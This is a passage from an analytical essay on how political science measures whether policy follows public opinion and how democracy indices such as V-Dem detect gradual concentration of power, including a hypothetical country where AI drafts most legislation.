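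The poor did worst. When they were the only group in favor, 19 percent of proposals passed, no more than when all three groups were opposed. But only 70 proposals had support from the poor alone.

Bashir (2015) criticized the regression because the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94, which makes their effects hard to separate. He simulated data in which the middle's true effect was about 0.4 and found that the regression still estimated it as near zero more than 20 percent of the time. Gilens replied that Bashir had generated about 50,000 simulated datasets and kept only the 5 percent that resembled the real one, which selected for weak effects. Without this filter, and with a continuous outcome instead of a yes-or-no one, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were near zero.

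Gilens had the stronger argument in that exchange, but the estimates have another weakness. Both groups answer the same question in the same survey, so loaded wording can raise support in both. Gilens and Page corrected for this, which reduced the correlation between the two groups' preferences to 0.78. They considered the uncorrected results implausible. Nobody knows how large the correction should be, and the political scientist Peter Enns later showed that the estimates depend heavily on its size.

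Enns also argued that disagreement matters less than it appears to. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he gives the example of a middle class whose support is 12 points higher than that of the affluent for both school funding (72 percent against 60) and a higher minimum wage (52 against 40). Both groups still support school funding more, so a government with time for only one of the two policies would choose school funding whichever group it followed. In Gilens's data, the groups were within 10 points of each other on 82 percent of questions, and even on the rest their support had a correlation of 0.68.

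In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens responded that such coincidences are no substitute for influence. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns pointed out in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this result came from 5 percent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate would have changed only about 20 outcomes in over two decades.

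Twenty outcomes could still matter a great deal, because the groups disagreed about trade, taxes and business regulation. People who get what they want by coincidence also lose it when interests diverge, which might happen if AI enriched company owners while wages stagnated.

### How two rising lines can make a flat one

In his earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the influence of the affluent from that of the poor by using only proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. He estimated an effect of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that this method creates the difference between the two estimates. Four invented proposals illustrate how this can happen.

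| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair, the proposal that more poor people support is more likely to pass. But the best-fitting straight line through all four points is flat, so someone relying on a regression would conclude that the government ignores the poor. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the proposals that the affluent like more start with a higher chance of passing and were constructed to have less support among the poor.

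When Enns allowed for the different starting points, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He doesn't conclude that the two have equal influence, because his corrected method also gave nearly equal estimates in simulations where the government listened only to the affluent. Enns thinks the data can't show whose preferences count. They can show that policy follows the public as a whole, including the affluent, even after allowing for business groups.

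The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), he pointed out that proposals still pass more often when the affluent favor them more than the poor do, which is roughly what people mean by the rich having more influence. Enns answered that this pattern also holds for proposals that most affluent people dislike. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million, and a better chance of passing the cut would not have helped the 83 percent of affluent people who didn't favor it.

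Gelman's doubt seems reasonable. Whether the affluent like a proposal more than the poor do is a rough measure of affluent support, so Enns's correction may remove some of the influence that the test is meant to detect.

Gelman and Enns agree that the survey data do not cover the very rich. The people Gilens calls "affluent" had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns notes that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn about as much as a family at the 90th percentile in 2022. If AI profits went to a few thousand shareholders, surveys like these would include almost none of them.

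### Countries with less campaign money

Many people blame campaign donations for unequal responsiveness in the United States. Researchers have therefore repeated the analysis in countries where private donations matter much less. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer (2021) used about 750 German proposals from 1980 to 2013, and Wouter Schakel (2021) used about 300 Dutch ones. Ruben Mathisen (2023) studied Norway from the 1960s onward, and Mikael Persson has studied Sweden. In all four countries, policy corresponded more closely to what better-off people wanted. *Unequal Democracies* (2024), edited by Lupu and Pontusson, includes a pooled analysis of the four countries with the same result.

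Noam Lupu and Zach Warner (2022) compared the political views of citizens and legislators in 52 countries and found that legislators' views were generally closer to those of the affluent. Because the study compared opinions, it doesn't show what the legislators went on to do.

If these results are right, donations can't be the whole explanation. Most legislators have university degrees and had well-paid careers, so they may share the views of other well-off people. Richer people also vote more, and limits on donations would change neither of these things.

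Enns's criticism also applies in Europe. Schakel and Mathisen also restricted analyses to proposals with a gap in support, and other studies included the gap itself as a variable, which Enns shows can be just as misleading. Because the studies share a flaw, their similar results in four countries are weaker confirmation. Persson and Anders Sundell compared how often each group got the policy it wanted in dozens of countries, and titled their article *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*.

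Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (2020). They found that taxes and spending in rich democracies largely reflect the economic interests of the middle class, and that the middle class's power over these policies has stayed stable while inequality has risen. The rich had little influence beyond what one would expect when their parties were in a governing coalition. However, a policy can serve people's economic interests even if it isn't the one they asked for.

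### The public as a thermostat

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, two of Branham's co-authors, developed a different approach that follows government spending over time. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), which covers the United States, Britain and Canada, they compare the public to a thermostat. People call for more spending when there is too little and stop when there is enough. In simplified form,

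$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t \qquad\qquad P_{t+1} - P_t = \gamma R_t + \text{other factors}$$

$P_t$ is what the government spends in year $t$, $P^*_t$ is what people want it to spend, and $R_t$ is the gap between the two. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures responsiveness. Few people could name an ideal budget, so surveys ask whether the government spends too much or too little. Researchers use the balance of answers as a measure of $R_t$.

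Suppose people want the government to spend 100 per person on care for the elderly, and it spends 80. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, spending rises to 90 after one year and 95 after two, and public demand for more spending falls. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, closing half the gap takes almost seven years.

Soroka and Wlezien found that governments adjusted spending in this way in many of the areas people cared about. The public also adjusted its demands, though less where several levels of government shared responsibility and people could not easily tell which level was spending what.

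A fall in $\gamma$ between decades could reflect a loss of leverage, but it could also come from a debt crisis that stops governments from spending more even when they want to please people. Each area of spending yields only one observation a year, so estimates for a single decade are very uncertain. The method also can't show whose demands the government follows, because rich and poor people tend to change their minds in the same direction at the same time. And it misses issues that involve little government spending, such as police surveillance or who controls an AI system.

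### Doing what people want without having to

None of these studies directly measures leverage. A government may do what people want because it fears them, because it agrees with them or because it persuaded them beforehand.

| | Palaceland | Voteland |
|---|---|---|
| Popular proposals the government also likes | 80 | 40 |
| How many of those it adopts | 80 | 40 |
| Popular proposals the government dislikes | 20 | 60 |
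| How many of those it adopts | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement with the public | 80% | 60% |
| Adoption against its own wishes | 0% | 33% |

Palaceland's people have no leverage, even though their government looks more responsive. Their ruler shares most of their views, but his successor may not. To measure leverage, we would need the information in the last row, which researchers can rarely fill in because governments don't publish what they would have done if they hadn't needed to worry about the public.

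An experiment can at least show that opinion affects decisions. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before the state legislature. They then randomly chose half of the legislators in one chamber and sent them the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted. They may have feared losing their seats, or they may have wanted to represent their districts well but lacked the information.

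The timing of elections helps separate these motives, because a government should fear losing more when an election is near. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens found that policy was more responsive to the public around presidential elections. A government that merely shared people's views would have no reason to be more responsive at those times. This is some of the better evidence that the threat of removal accounts for part of the agreement, although Gilens's data have the problems described above.

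### What a record over time would need

In Marland, the invented country from earlier, researchers could test whether people had lost leverage by checking whether the government still acted on six in ten of their wishes. The same test in a real country would take far more data than anyone has collected. Gilens's dataset contains 185 disagreements between the middle and the affluent over 22 years. With that many in each of two periods, the middle's share of wins would have to fall by about 10 points before researchers could rule out chance ($1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/185} \approx 0.10$). Detecting a 5-point fall would take roughly four times as many disagreements, which means about 7,000 proposals per period.

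The proposals would also have to be comparable over time. Pollsters ask about ideas already under discussion. If a government stopped considering something people wanted, pollsters might eventually stop asking about it, and the government would look more responsive. Asking a fixed set of questions every year, along with an open question about what people want the government to do, would reduce this problem.

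A change of government can also look like a change in citizens' leverage. Enns found that policy between 1999 and 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, followed the wishes of strong Republicans and showed no clear relationship to those of strong Democrats. The two groups were at least 10 points apart on 72 percent of questions, far more often than affluent and middle-income citizens were. Grossmann and Isaac (2022), in *Political Parties and Interest Groups in Unequal Public Influence on Policy Adoption*, therefore added the positions of party leaders and advocacy groups to the American data. Any time series of leverage should include these positions too.

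Language models could make this work much faster. Gilens's team spent many hours finding out what happened to each of 1,779 proposals. A model could search laws and news archives for tens of thousands, with people checking a random sample. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a study that used software to measure public sentiment in tweets about American governors during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study estimated how far that sentiment changed state policies, allowing for factors such as case numbers. However, Twitter users aren't a representative sample, and the study couldn't split them by income.

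Having a model guess what each group would say is riskier. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested models against real survey answers. On questions about capitalism in a Chinese sample, DeepSeek-V3 was least accurate for people with low incomes and people without a college degree. In a study of unequal responsiveness, errors like these could make the government appear to ignore poor people.

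Better statistical methods may help more with measuring opinion. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends a standard technique for estimating small groups' opinions from national surveys to cover several issues at once. Covering issues together matters because legislators weigh them against each other. A legislator who votes against her district on trade may be making up for it by voting with the district on health care, but a study that takes each issue separately would count the trade vote as a failure to represent the district.

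The closest thing to a suitable series covers the American states. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw (2018) estimated how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies tended to follow, slowly at first but substantially over many years. Much of the change came from politicians who adapted and stayed in office, as one would expect if they feared being voted out. Responsiveness increased over the period, and limits on campaign money did not appear to affect it.

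Eight decades of data for 50 governments are enough to detect a gradual trend, which no national study can yet do. But the series measures opinion on a general liberal-to-conservative scale, so a state could match its public's overall position while ignoring what most people wanted on a particular issue. The series also doesn't separate rich from poor, and it ends before AI could have had any effect.

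## How democracy indices are built and how they detect gradual concentration of power

Hardly any place outside the American states has decades of data on whether policy follows public opinion, but nearly every country has a democracy score that researchers update every year. If an elected leader were slowly taking control of the courts, the media and the election rules, most people would look to those scores for a warning. Whether and how soon a warning came would depend on how researchers build the scores.

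### How experts' answers become ratings

V-Dem gets most of its data by surveying experts on each country. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), it has recruited over 5,000 of them, about 70 percent of whom work at universities. It aims for at least five experts per country on each topic, three of them nationals or permanent residents, and turns away people with close ties to a party or government. It keeps their names secret because taking part could be dangerous and because some governments would like to influence the experts' ratings.

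Experts answer most questions on a scale such as 0 to 4. For example, they rate violence between civilians during an election from 0 (widespread, with many deaths) to 4 (none). But one expert's 2 may be another's 3. V-Dem's statistical model therefore treats each rating as an imperfect reading of the country's true position on a continuous scale. In simplified form, the probability that expert $r$ gives a country a rating of $k$ or lower is

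$$\Pr(y_r \le k) = \Phi(\tau_{r,k} - \beta_r z)$$

Here $z$ is the country's true position, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The threshold $\tau_{r,k}$ is the point at which the expert moves from $k$ to the next rating up, so strict experts have high thresholds. The coefficient $\beta_r$ is the expert's reliability. If it is close to zero, the expert's ratings hardly depend on $z$, and the model gives them little weight.

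Suppose two experts, each with a reliability of 1, rate a country whose true position is 1. The strict expert switches from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 at position 1.5, and the lenient expert switches at 0.5. The strict expert then has a 69 percent chance of rating the country 2 or lower, and the lenient expert has a 31 percent chance.

If every expert rated only one country, the model couldn't distinguish a strict expert from a bad government. About 12 percent of experts therefore rate at least one other country. Many also rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Because everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, differences in their ratings show how strict each expert is.

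The model estimates how strict each expert is mainly from disagreement among experts. If all the experts became more pessimistic together, the shift would produce little disagreement, and scores would fall even if nothing had changed in the countries they rate. Vignettes could reveal such a shift only if V-Dem compared experts' ratings of the same vignettes across years.

### The formula

V-Dem combines some of its 531 indicators into a smaller number of components. Five of these, each from 0 to 1, make up the Electoral Democracy Index: elected officials ($O$), suffrage ($S$), clean elections ($C$), freedom of association ($A$) and freedom of expression, including the media ($E$). The index is half a product and half a weighted average:

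$$P = \frac{1}{2}\,(O \times S \times C \times A \times E) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{O + S}{8} + \frac{C + A + E}{4}\right)$$

The average allows a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, but a zero in any area makes the product zero, however high the other scores are. Coppedge and colleagues saw good arguments for both approaches and gave them equal weight.

Stepland, an invented democracy, scores 1.00 for elected officials and suffrage, 0.95 for clean elections, 0.90 for association and 0.95 for expression. The product is 0.812 and the average is 0.950, so its overall score is their midpoint, 0.881. If only expression fell, to 0.65, the overall score would fall to 0.715. More than three quarters of that loss would come from the product.

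Courts and parliament don't appear in this formula. They enter through the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines $P$ with a liberal component, $L$:

$$\text{LDI} = 0.25\,P^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,P^{1.585} L$$

$L$ is the average of three scores: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints, and civil liberties and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists these as 0.61, 0.84 and 0.82 for the United States in 2025. With their average of 0.76 and an electoral score of 0.74, the formula gives 0.58. V-Dem's published figure is 0.57 because it runs the formula on many simulated values and takes the median.

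V-Dem has no index of whether the majority gets the policies it wants. Coppedge and colleagues include majority rule among seven principles of democracy but found no defensible way to measure it fully.

### How the other indices differ

| Index | Scale | Who rates countries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | Usually five or more experts per topic, combined by a model | Elections and the freedoms they need |
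| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | Analysts answer 25 questions, and staff and advisers review the scores | Political rights (40 points) and civil liberties (60 points) |
| Polity | −10 to 10 | A small research team that follows written coding rules | How a country chooses and limits its chief executive, and how open political competition is |
| Economist Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | Analysts answer 60 questions, partly from opinion surveys | Elections and liberties, plus participation, political culture and how well government functions |

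The indices mostly agree about which countries are democratic. V-Dem's electoral index has a correlation of 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights score. But large differences between countries, such as Denmark and North Korea, can produce high correlations even if the indices would not all detect the same slow decline in Denmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) presents four indices side by side instead of choosing one, which seems sensible.

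### The world at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in autocracies. Twenty-one countries are close enough to the line between the two that the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. They also find 44 countries in autocratization, V-Dem's word for a substantial and sustained fall in the democracy score, and 18 moving the other way.

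For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem no longer rates the United States as a liberal democracy. It now classes the country as an electoral democracy, but close enough to the threshold that it could still belong in the higher category. The country's liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. V-Dem's Steering Committee calls this by far the largest one-year drop in the United States since 1789. The electoral democracy score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. It could not easily have fallen much further, because experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still uses their ratings of the 2024 election.

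The global trend depends on how countries are weighted. If all countries count equally, democracy is back at its 1995 level and 10 percent below its peak. Weighted by population, it is back at its 1978 level and 30 percent below its peak, because India and the United States have so many people. Nord and colleagues prefer the second measure and write that democratic gains have been almost eradicated. The V-Dem Steering Committee, describing the same data, points out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single country's trend is more useful than either global average for tracking citizens' leverage.

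### Why each legal step looks harmless

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed that coups and blatant election fraud had become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders more often weakened the checks on their power one at a time, usually through parliaments, courts or referendums. She called this executive aggrandizement, and unlike a coup, it does not end democracy on a single day.

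Many democracies have a retirement age for judges, and there are respectable reasons for a government to change it. But if lowering it forces out a large share of senior judges at once, and the ruling party has just taken control of judicial appointments, the party gets to pick much of the judiciary. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" in 2013 for a state assembled from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy. The damage comes from how the rules combine, even though critics who examine one law at a time can usually find a precedent for it abroad.

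V-Dem's formula doesn't capture this well. If a country with a perfect score lost a tenth on just one component, its electoral score would fall by about 0.06. Counted separately, such losses on all five components would add up to 0.30, but together they would lower the score by only 0.25. In the product, each later loss counts for less because the other components are already lower. If Scheppele is right, the later steps should often count for more, since they remove whatever could have reversed the earlier ones. Experts may allow for this when they rate the individual indicators.

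### When a decline counts as an episode

V-Dem uses a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation to identify which countries are autocratizing. It looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 in a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index. If these add up to more than 0.1 within several years, V-Dem counts the country as being in an episode and dates the episode from the start of the decline. Smaller changes could be noise. For example, the uncertainty range for the American score in 2025 ran from 0.69 to 0.79, which is as wide as the total fall the method requires.

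Suppose Stepland elects a leader who sets about weakening the checks on his power.

| Year | What the government does | Component that falls | Electoral score | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes office | | 0.881 | |
| 1 | Fills the constitutional court with allies | None | 0.881 | 0 |
| 2 | Takes over the public broadcaster | Expression, to 0.90 | 0.854 | 0.028 |
| 3 | Helps friendly businessmen buy newspapers | Expression, to 0.85 | 0.826 | 0.055 |
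| 4 | Restricts groups with foreign funding | Association, to 0.85 | 0.799 | 0.082 |
| 5 | Rewrites the election rules and wins again | Clean elections, to 0.88 | 0.765 | 0.116 |

Stepland crosses the threshold in year 5. V-Dem publishes its scores the following March, so the public finds out in year 6, after the leader has won an election under his own rules. V-Dem then dates the episode to year 2, so in later editions it will look as if V-Dem had detected the problem early.

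The takeover of the court does not appear in this table because the method uses the electoral index. A leader who captured the courts and parliament but left the press and elections alone could greatly lower the liberal score without triggering an episode. The yearly threshold would also miss a country that lost 0.009 every year, although its score would fall by 0.18 in twenty years.

### Hungary

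Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and just over two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. Within a year it had limited the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, and had set up a media council whose members it chose for nine-year terms. In 2011 it passed a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 judges and rewrote the election law. In 2012 it lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change that November, but on the grounds of age discrimination rather than judicial independence.

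Elections came later in the sequence. In 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with 45 percent of the vote. In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation.

V-Dem couldn't have warned anyone when Hungary's decline began, because it finished its first round of data collection in autumn 2013 and published its first annual report in 2017. In its current data, the decline begins in Orbán's first year in office. Nord and colleagues say he took more than four years to lower Hungary's liberal score by about 0.22, the amount the United States' score has recently fallen. Had the episode method existed, it would therefore probably have flagged Hungary by around the 2014 election, when the new constitution and election law were already in force.

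V-Dem first announced that Hungary was no longer a democracy in its 2020 report, ten years after the first of these laws, and now dates the change to 2018. Freedom House moved Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in early 2019. Polity still gave Hungary the highest possible score for 2018, perhaps because its coding rules mostly cover formal institutions, which Orbán had kept.

Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. V-Dem's latest data describe the country on December 31, 2025, so they still classify it as an electoral autocracy. Its liberal score was 0.45 lower than in 2009, the largest fall among the 24 current episodes of autocratization that V-Dem doesn't link to a recent period of democratization. The next scores, due in March 2027, will be the first to cover the new government, and recovery may be slow. Poland voted out a similar government in 2023,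 but its score at the end of 2025 was still below its 2015 level. Nord and colleagues report that some of the old Polish government's changes have been hard to undo.

### Late flags, false alarms and faster monitors

V-Dem added ten countries to its list of autocratizers in 2026, some of them long after their declines began. Croatia's decline dates from 2012, Cambodia's from 2015 and Togo's from 2016. Cambodia's score fell so little each year that it took a decade to cross the threshold. V-Dem also publishes a watchlist of countries close to the threshold, which can give earlier warning. Four of the ten had been on it the year before and two more had been listed as near misses, but the United States was in neither group.

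The method is also slow to show that a decline has stopped. The 2025 report listed Comoros, Tanzania and Bangladesh as autocratizing, but in V-Dem's current data those episodes end in 2020 or 2021. All three countries had declined and stayed at the lower level, but the listings would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether they were still declining.

Some changes in a country's score don't reflect political change. According to V-Dem's *Cautionary notes*, when fewer than five experts rate an indicator, the score can move because one of them left. V-Dem also recalculates every year's scores with each release, so comparing a country's score in the 2020 report with its score in the 2026 report can show a change that appears in neither dataset. For this reason, V-Dem tells users in *Download the data* (2026) not to compare versions.

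Britain is a more debatable case. V-Dem dates its decline from 2020 and attributes it largely to less freedom of expression and weaker media. But voters replaced the governing party in 2024, so the decline spans two rival governments and doesn't reflect one leader entrenching himself. An episode shows only that a score fell, so researchers still have to check whether anyone gained power from it.

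Faster monitors exist, mainly for the United States. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, surveys hundreds of colleagues several times a year and asks them to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, thirteen months before V-Dem published its score for 2025. This faster method uses a simple average, without V-Dem's adjustments for raters' strictness and reliability. The respondents also mostly follow the same news, so a shared overreaction would distort the average.

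Some datasets record events instead of asking for ratings. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) describes 23,421 events in 156 countries, in 76 categories that cover both erosion and resistance to it. Such a list can show which step came first, as in Hungary. It doesn't give earlier warning than ratings, because the version released in December 2025 stops at 2023. It also has four times as many observations as the previous version, so a rising count may just reflect a more thorough search.

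### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether falling scores reflect falling democracy, as the discussion so far has assumed. They collected indicators that need little judgment, such as whether incumbents lose elections and accept defeat, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, while expert ratings showed a decline.

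Little and Meng considered two explanations. Experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in trouble. Or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. They found the second incomplete, because leaders who had become better at tilting elections should have been winning more of them. They couldn't rule out that democracy was declining only in ways that take judgment to detect, but they saw no good evidence for it.

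V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that countable indicators leave out much of democracy, and that they had found little sign in their own tests of experts growing harsher. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Judgments are more open to bias, but objective indicators can miss what is hard to measure.

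V-Dem's scores are also evidence against general pessimism among its experts, which should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. Most countries' scores barely changed in 2025, several improved, and the United States fell about three times as far on the liberal index as the country with the next largest drop. Experts could still be too harsh on governments that get a lot of bad press. This worry is strongest for the United States, where most of the raters are presumably American academics with strong views about the president.

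Worldwide election results are a poor way to detect a problem that affects a minority of countries. Suppose the world holds 60 national elections a year and incumbents lose 40 percent of them. If five of the 60 governments then tilt the contest enough to cut their own risk of losing from 40 to 10 percent, the worldwide rate falls only to 37.5 percent. Even with 600 elections in each decade, chance would often produce a difference that large between decades. Little and Meng's results are therefore compatible with serious damage in a dozen democracies. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), their reply to critics, Little and Meng say that everyone in the debate agrees backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

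Counting also takes judgment, because people disagree about what makes an election a defeat for the incumbent. The philosopher of science Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three aspects of objectivity in this dispute, so dividing measures into objective and subjective ones is probably too simple.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. In the United States, the fall in expert scores coincided with countable changes. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his entire first term, while Congress passed 49 laws. He also dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. A measure based on who wins elections would have missed these changes. Counts like these don't depend on an expert's mood, but they are crude, since an order can be trivial and a law can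 run to a thousand pages.

V-Dem called the 2026 midterms a critical test of American elections. Franzen reports that the president's party lost both houses that November, which would be unlikely if the vote had been rigged in its favor. The result doesn't settle how experts will rate the campaign, or whether Congress will now check the president more.

Hungary and Serbia fit Little and Meng's argument better. V-Dem rated both as electoral autocracies at the end of 2025. Orbán lost the election the following April, and Xinhua reported that in October Serbia's student-backed list won a majority in parliament and removed the ruling party from power. Hern and Jacob found that such defeats are uncommon in autocracies. A ruling party can also lose an election tilted in its favor if enough people vote against it, so the defeats don't prove the experts wrong about the courts or the press. But people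 in both countries could still remove their government, and V-Dem's label would have led many readers to assume they couldn't.

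## What the indices would miss if nobody seized power

Hungary and Serbia had low democracy scores even though their people could still vote a government out. A country could also keep a high score while its people lost leverage, and this opposite error matters more for the argument about AI.

Keepland is another invented democracy. Over twenty years, the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages and payrolls falls from 75 percent to 30 percent, and its number of soldiers and police falls from 60,000 to 30,000. By then, AI systems draft most regulations and bills, and officials adopt four out of five drafts unchanged. Nobody has postponed an election, packed a court or closed a newspaper, and voters have changed the governing party twice.

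### Keepland's scores, component by component

V-Dem's electoral and liberal indices have eight components between them. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, set out what goes into each one.

| Component | What V-Dem asks about | Likely change in Keepland |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Whether voters choose the chief executive and legislature, directly or indirectly | None |
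| Suffrage | Share of adult citizens with the legal right to vote | None |
| Clean elections | Fraud, vote buying, intimidation, violence and a neutral election authority | None |
| Freedom of association | Whether parties and civic groups can form and operate | None |
| Freedom of expression | Censorship, harassment of journalists, media bias, open discussion | None |
| Judicial constraints | Whether courts are independent and the government obeys them | None |
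| Legislative constraints | Whether parliament and watchdogs question and investigate the government | Probably none |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | Impartial officials, predictable laws, access to justice, personal freedoms | Small, in either direction |

Experts have no reason to lower Keepland's score on any of the first five components, which make up the electoral index. These components measure how leaders reach office and what people are free to do, but not what the government needs from its people.

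V-Dem's index of legislative constraints comes closest to measuring the change in how Keepland makes rules. V-Dem asks experts whether parliament routinely questions officials, which Keepland's parliament does, and how likely parliament would be to investigate the government for unconstitutional, illegal or unethical activity. Adopting an AI system's draft unchanged doesn't normally fall into any of these categories, so an expert who disliked the practice would have no obvious place to say so.

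The last component could even rise, because software that treats every application alike might make public administration look more impartial. But experts might rate the laws as less transparent if AI systems produced more rules than people could follow.

If some experts interpreted the questions more broadly than the wording supports, and Keepland's score for legislative constraints fell by 0.10, its liberal score would fall by only about 0.02, given its electoral score of 0.88. V-Dem's method for flagging declines uses the electoral score, which wouldn't change. Reweighting the index wouldn't show a decline either, because all eight components would stay nearly constant.

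### What V-Dem asks outside the two indices

V-Dem has hundreds of other indicators, and a few measure something closer to what has changed. V-Dem (2026) lists which of them enter its five headline indices: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian.

| Indicator | Headline index | Likely change in Keepland |
|---|---|---|
| State's main source of revenue | None | None, if the new money comes from taxes on profits |
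| Size of the groups the regime relies on | None | Probably none |
| Whether laws need the lower chamber's approval | None | None |
| Power by socioeconomic position | Egalitarian | Down, if the rich visibly gain influence |
| Universal or means-tested welfare | Egalitarian | Up, if the state pays everyone an income |
| Range of consultation | Deliberative | None, if hearings continue |
| Engaged society | Deliberative | None |
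| Reasoned justification | Deliberative | Up, if it changes |
| Respect for counterarguments | Deliberative | Down by a step or two |

Keepland would get the same rating in both years on the revenue question, the obvious place to look for a fall in dependence, because the highest answer covers taxes on sales, income, company profits and capital together. A lower answer covers states that get their revenue from assets they control directly, such as oil fields. Experts might therefore mark Keepland down if its revenue came from a state-owned stake in AI companies, but not if it came from a tax on the same companies' profits.

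V-Dem comes closest to measuring dependence in its questions about which groups a regime relies on to stay in power. A group counts if the regime would be much more likely to fall without its support. Experts also estimate what share of adults belong to these groups, but the top answer is "more than 30 percent", so a fall from 90 to 35 percent would not change the answer. V-Dem defines "regime" as the rules for choosing leaders, and an expert may well think that Keepland's rules still depend on middle-class support. The clearest sign of change would be if experts instead named business elites as the most important group. In the 2025 codebook, these ratings stop at 2023, a year before most others.

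The University of Bremen's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position* describes a scale on which experts rate how political power is distributed between richer and poorer people. The lowest rating means that the wealthy have a virtual monopoly on political power. The scale could register a shift of influence toward the owners of AI companies. It would work less well if everybody lost influence together, because power could remain equally distributed among people who had little of it.

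The deliberative questions mostly concern how politicians and the public discuss policy. A government gets the top score for consultation if it involves elites from all parts of politics and society, and a country gets the top score for engaged society if ordinary people debate major policies freely. Keepland could get both top scores even if the comments changed nothing. Its score for reasoned justification might also rise, since AI systems can attach several careful arguments to every draft.

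Respect for counterarguments is the exception. The top answer requires politicians to frequently accept opposing arguments and change their position, while the second-highest lets them politely reject most of those arguments. If Keepland's politicians stopped changing drafts in response to criticism, experts who read the scale closely would lower this score. But this is one of five indicators in one component of an index that few people quote, and V-Dem notes that a substantial change on an index reflects changes on several indicators.

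### If voters can still remove the government

Perhaps the scores should stay the same. V-Dem's electoral index rests on the idea that regular elections make rulers responsive to citizens (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026, *Methodology*). Keepland's voters have removed two governments in twenty years. A voter who pays no tax has the same vote as one who does, and governments in rich democracies treat pensioners well without needing their work. A party that promised to rewrite the AI-drafted rules could win an election and then rewrite them.

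*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating to AI isn't a loss in itself, because people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper is mainly about catastrophe, but these three conditions are a useful standard for Keepland too. Officials there adopt four in five drafts unchanged, which could mean that they have stopped thinking or that most of the drafts are good.

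There is also a practical reason to keep dependence out of a democracy index. If V-Dem lowered a country's score whenever taxes moved away from wages, nobody could use the score to test whether that harms democracy, because the score would fall by definition.

This is a strong reason to leave the indices unchanged, but a weaker reason to be reassured by them. According to the codebook, responsiveness and accountability are "presumed to be achieved" when elections are clean, suffrage is extensive and groups can organize. The index measures those conditions, not responsiveness or accountability directly. In every established democracy so far, the government has also needed its people's taxes and work, so nobody has been able to check whether the presumption holds when a government doesn't need them.

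### Why a loss of dependence might stay hidden

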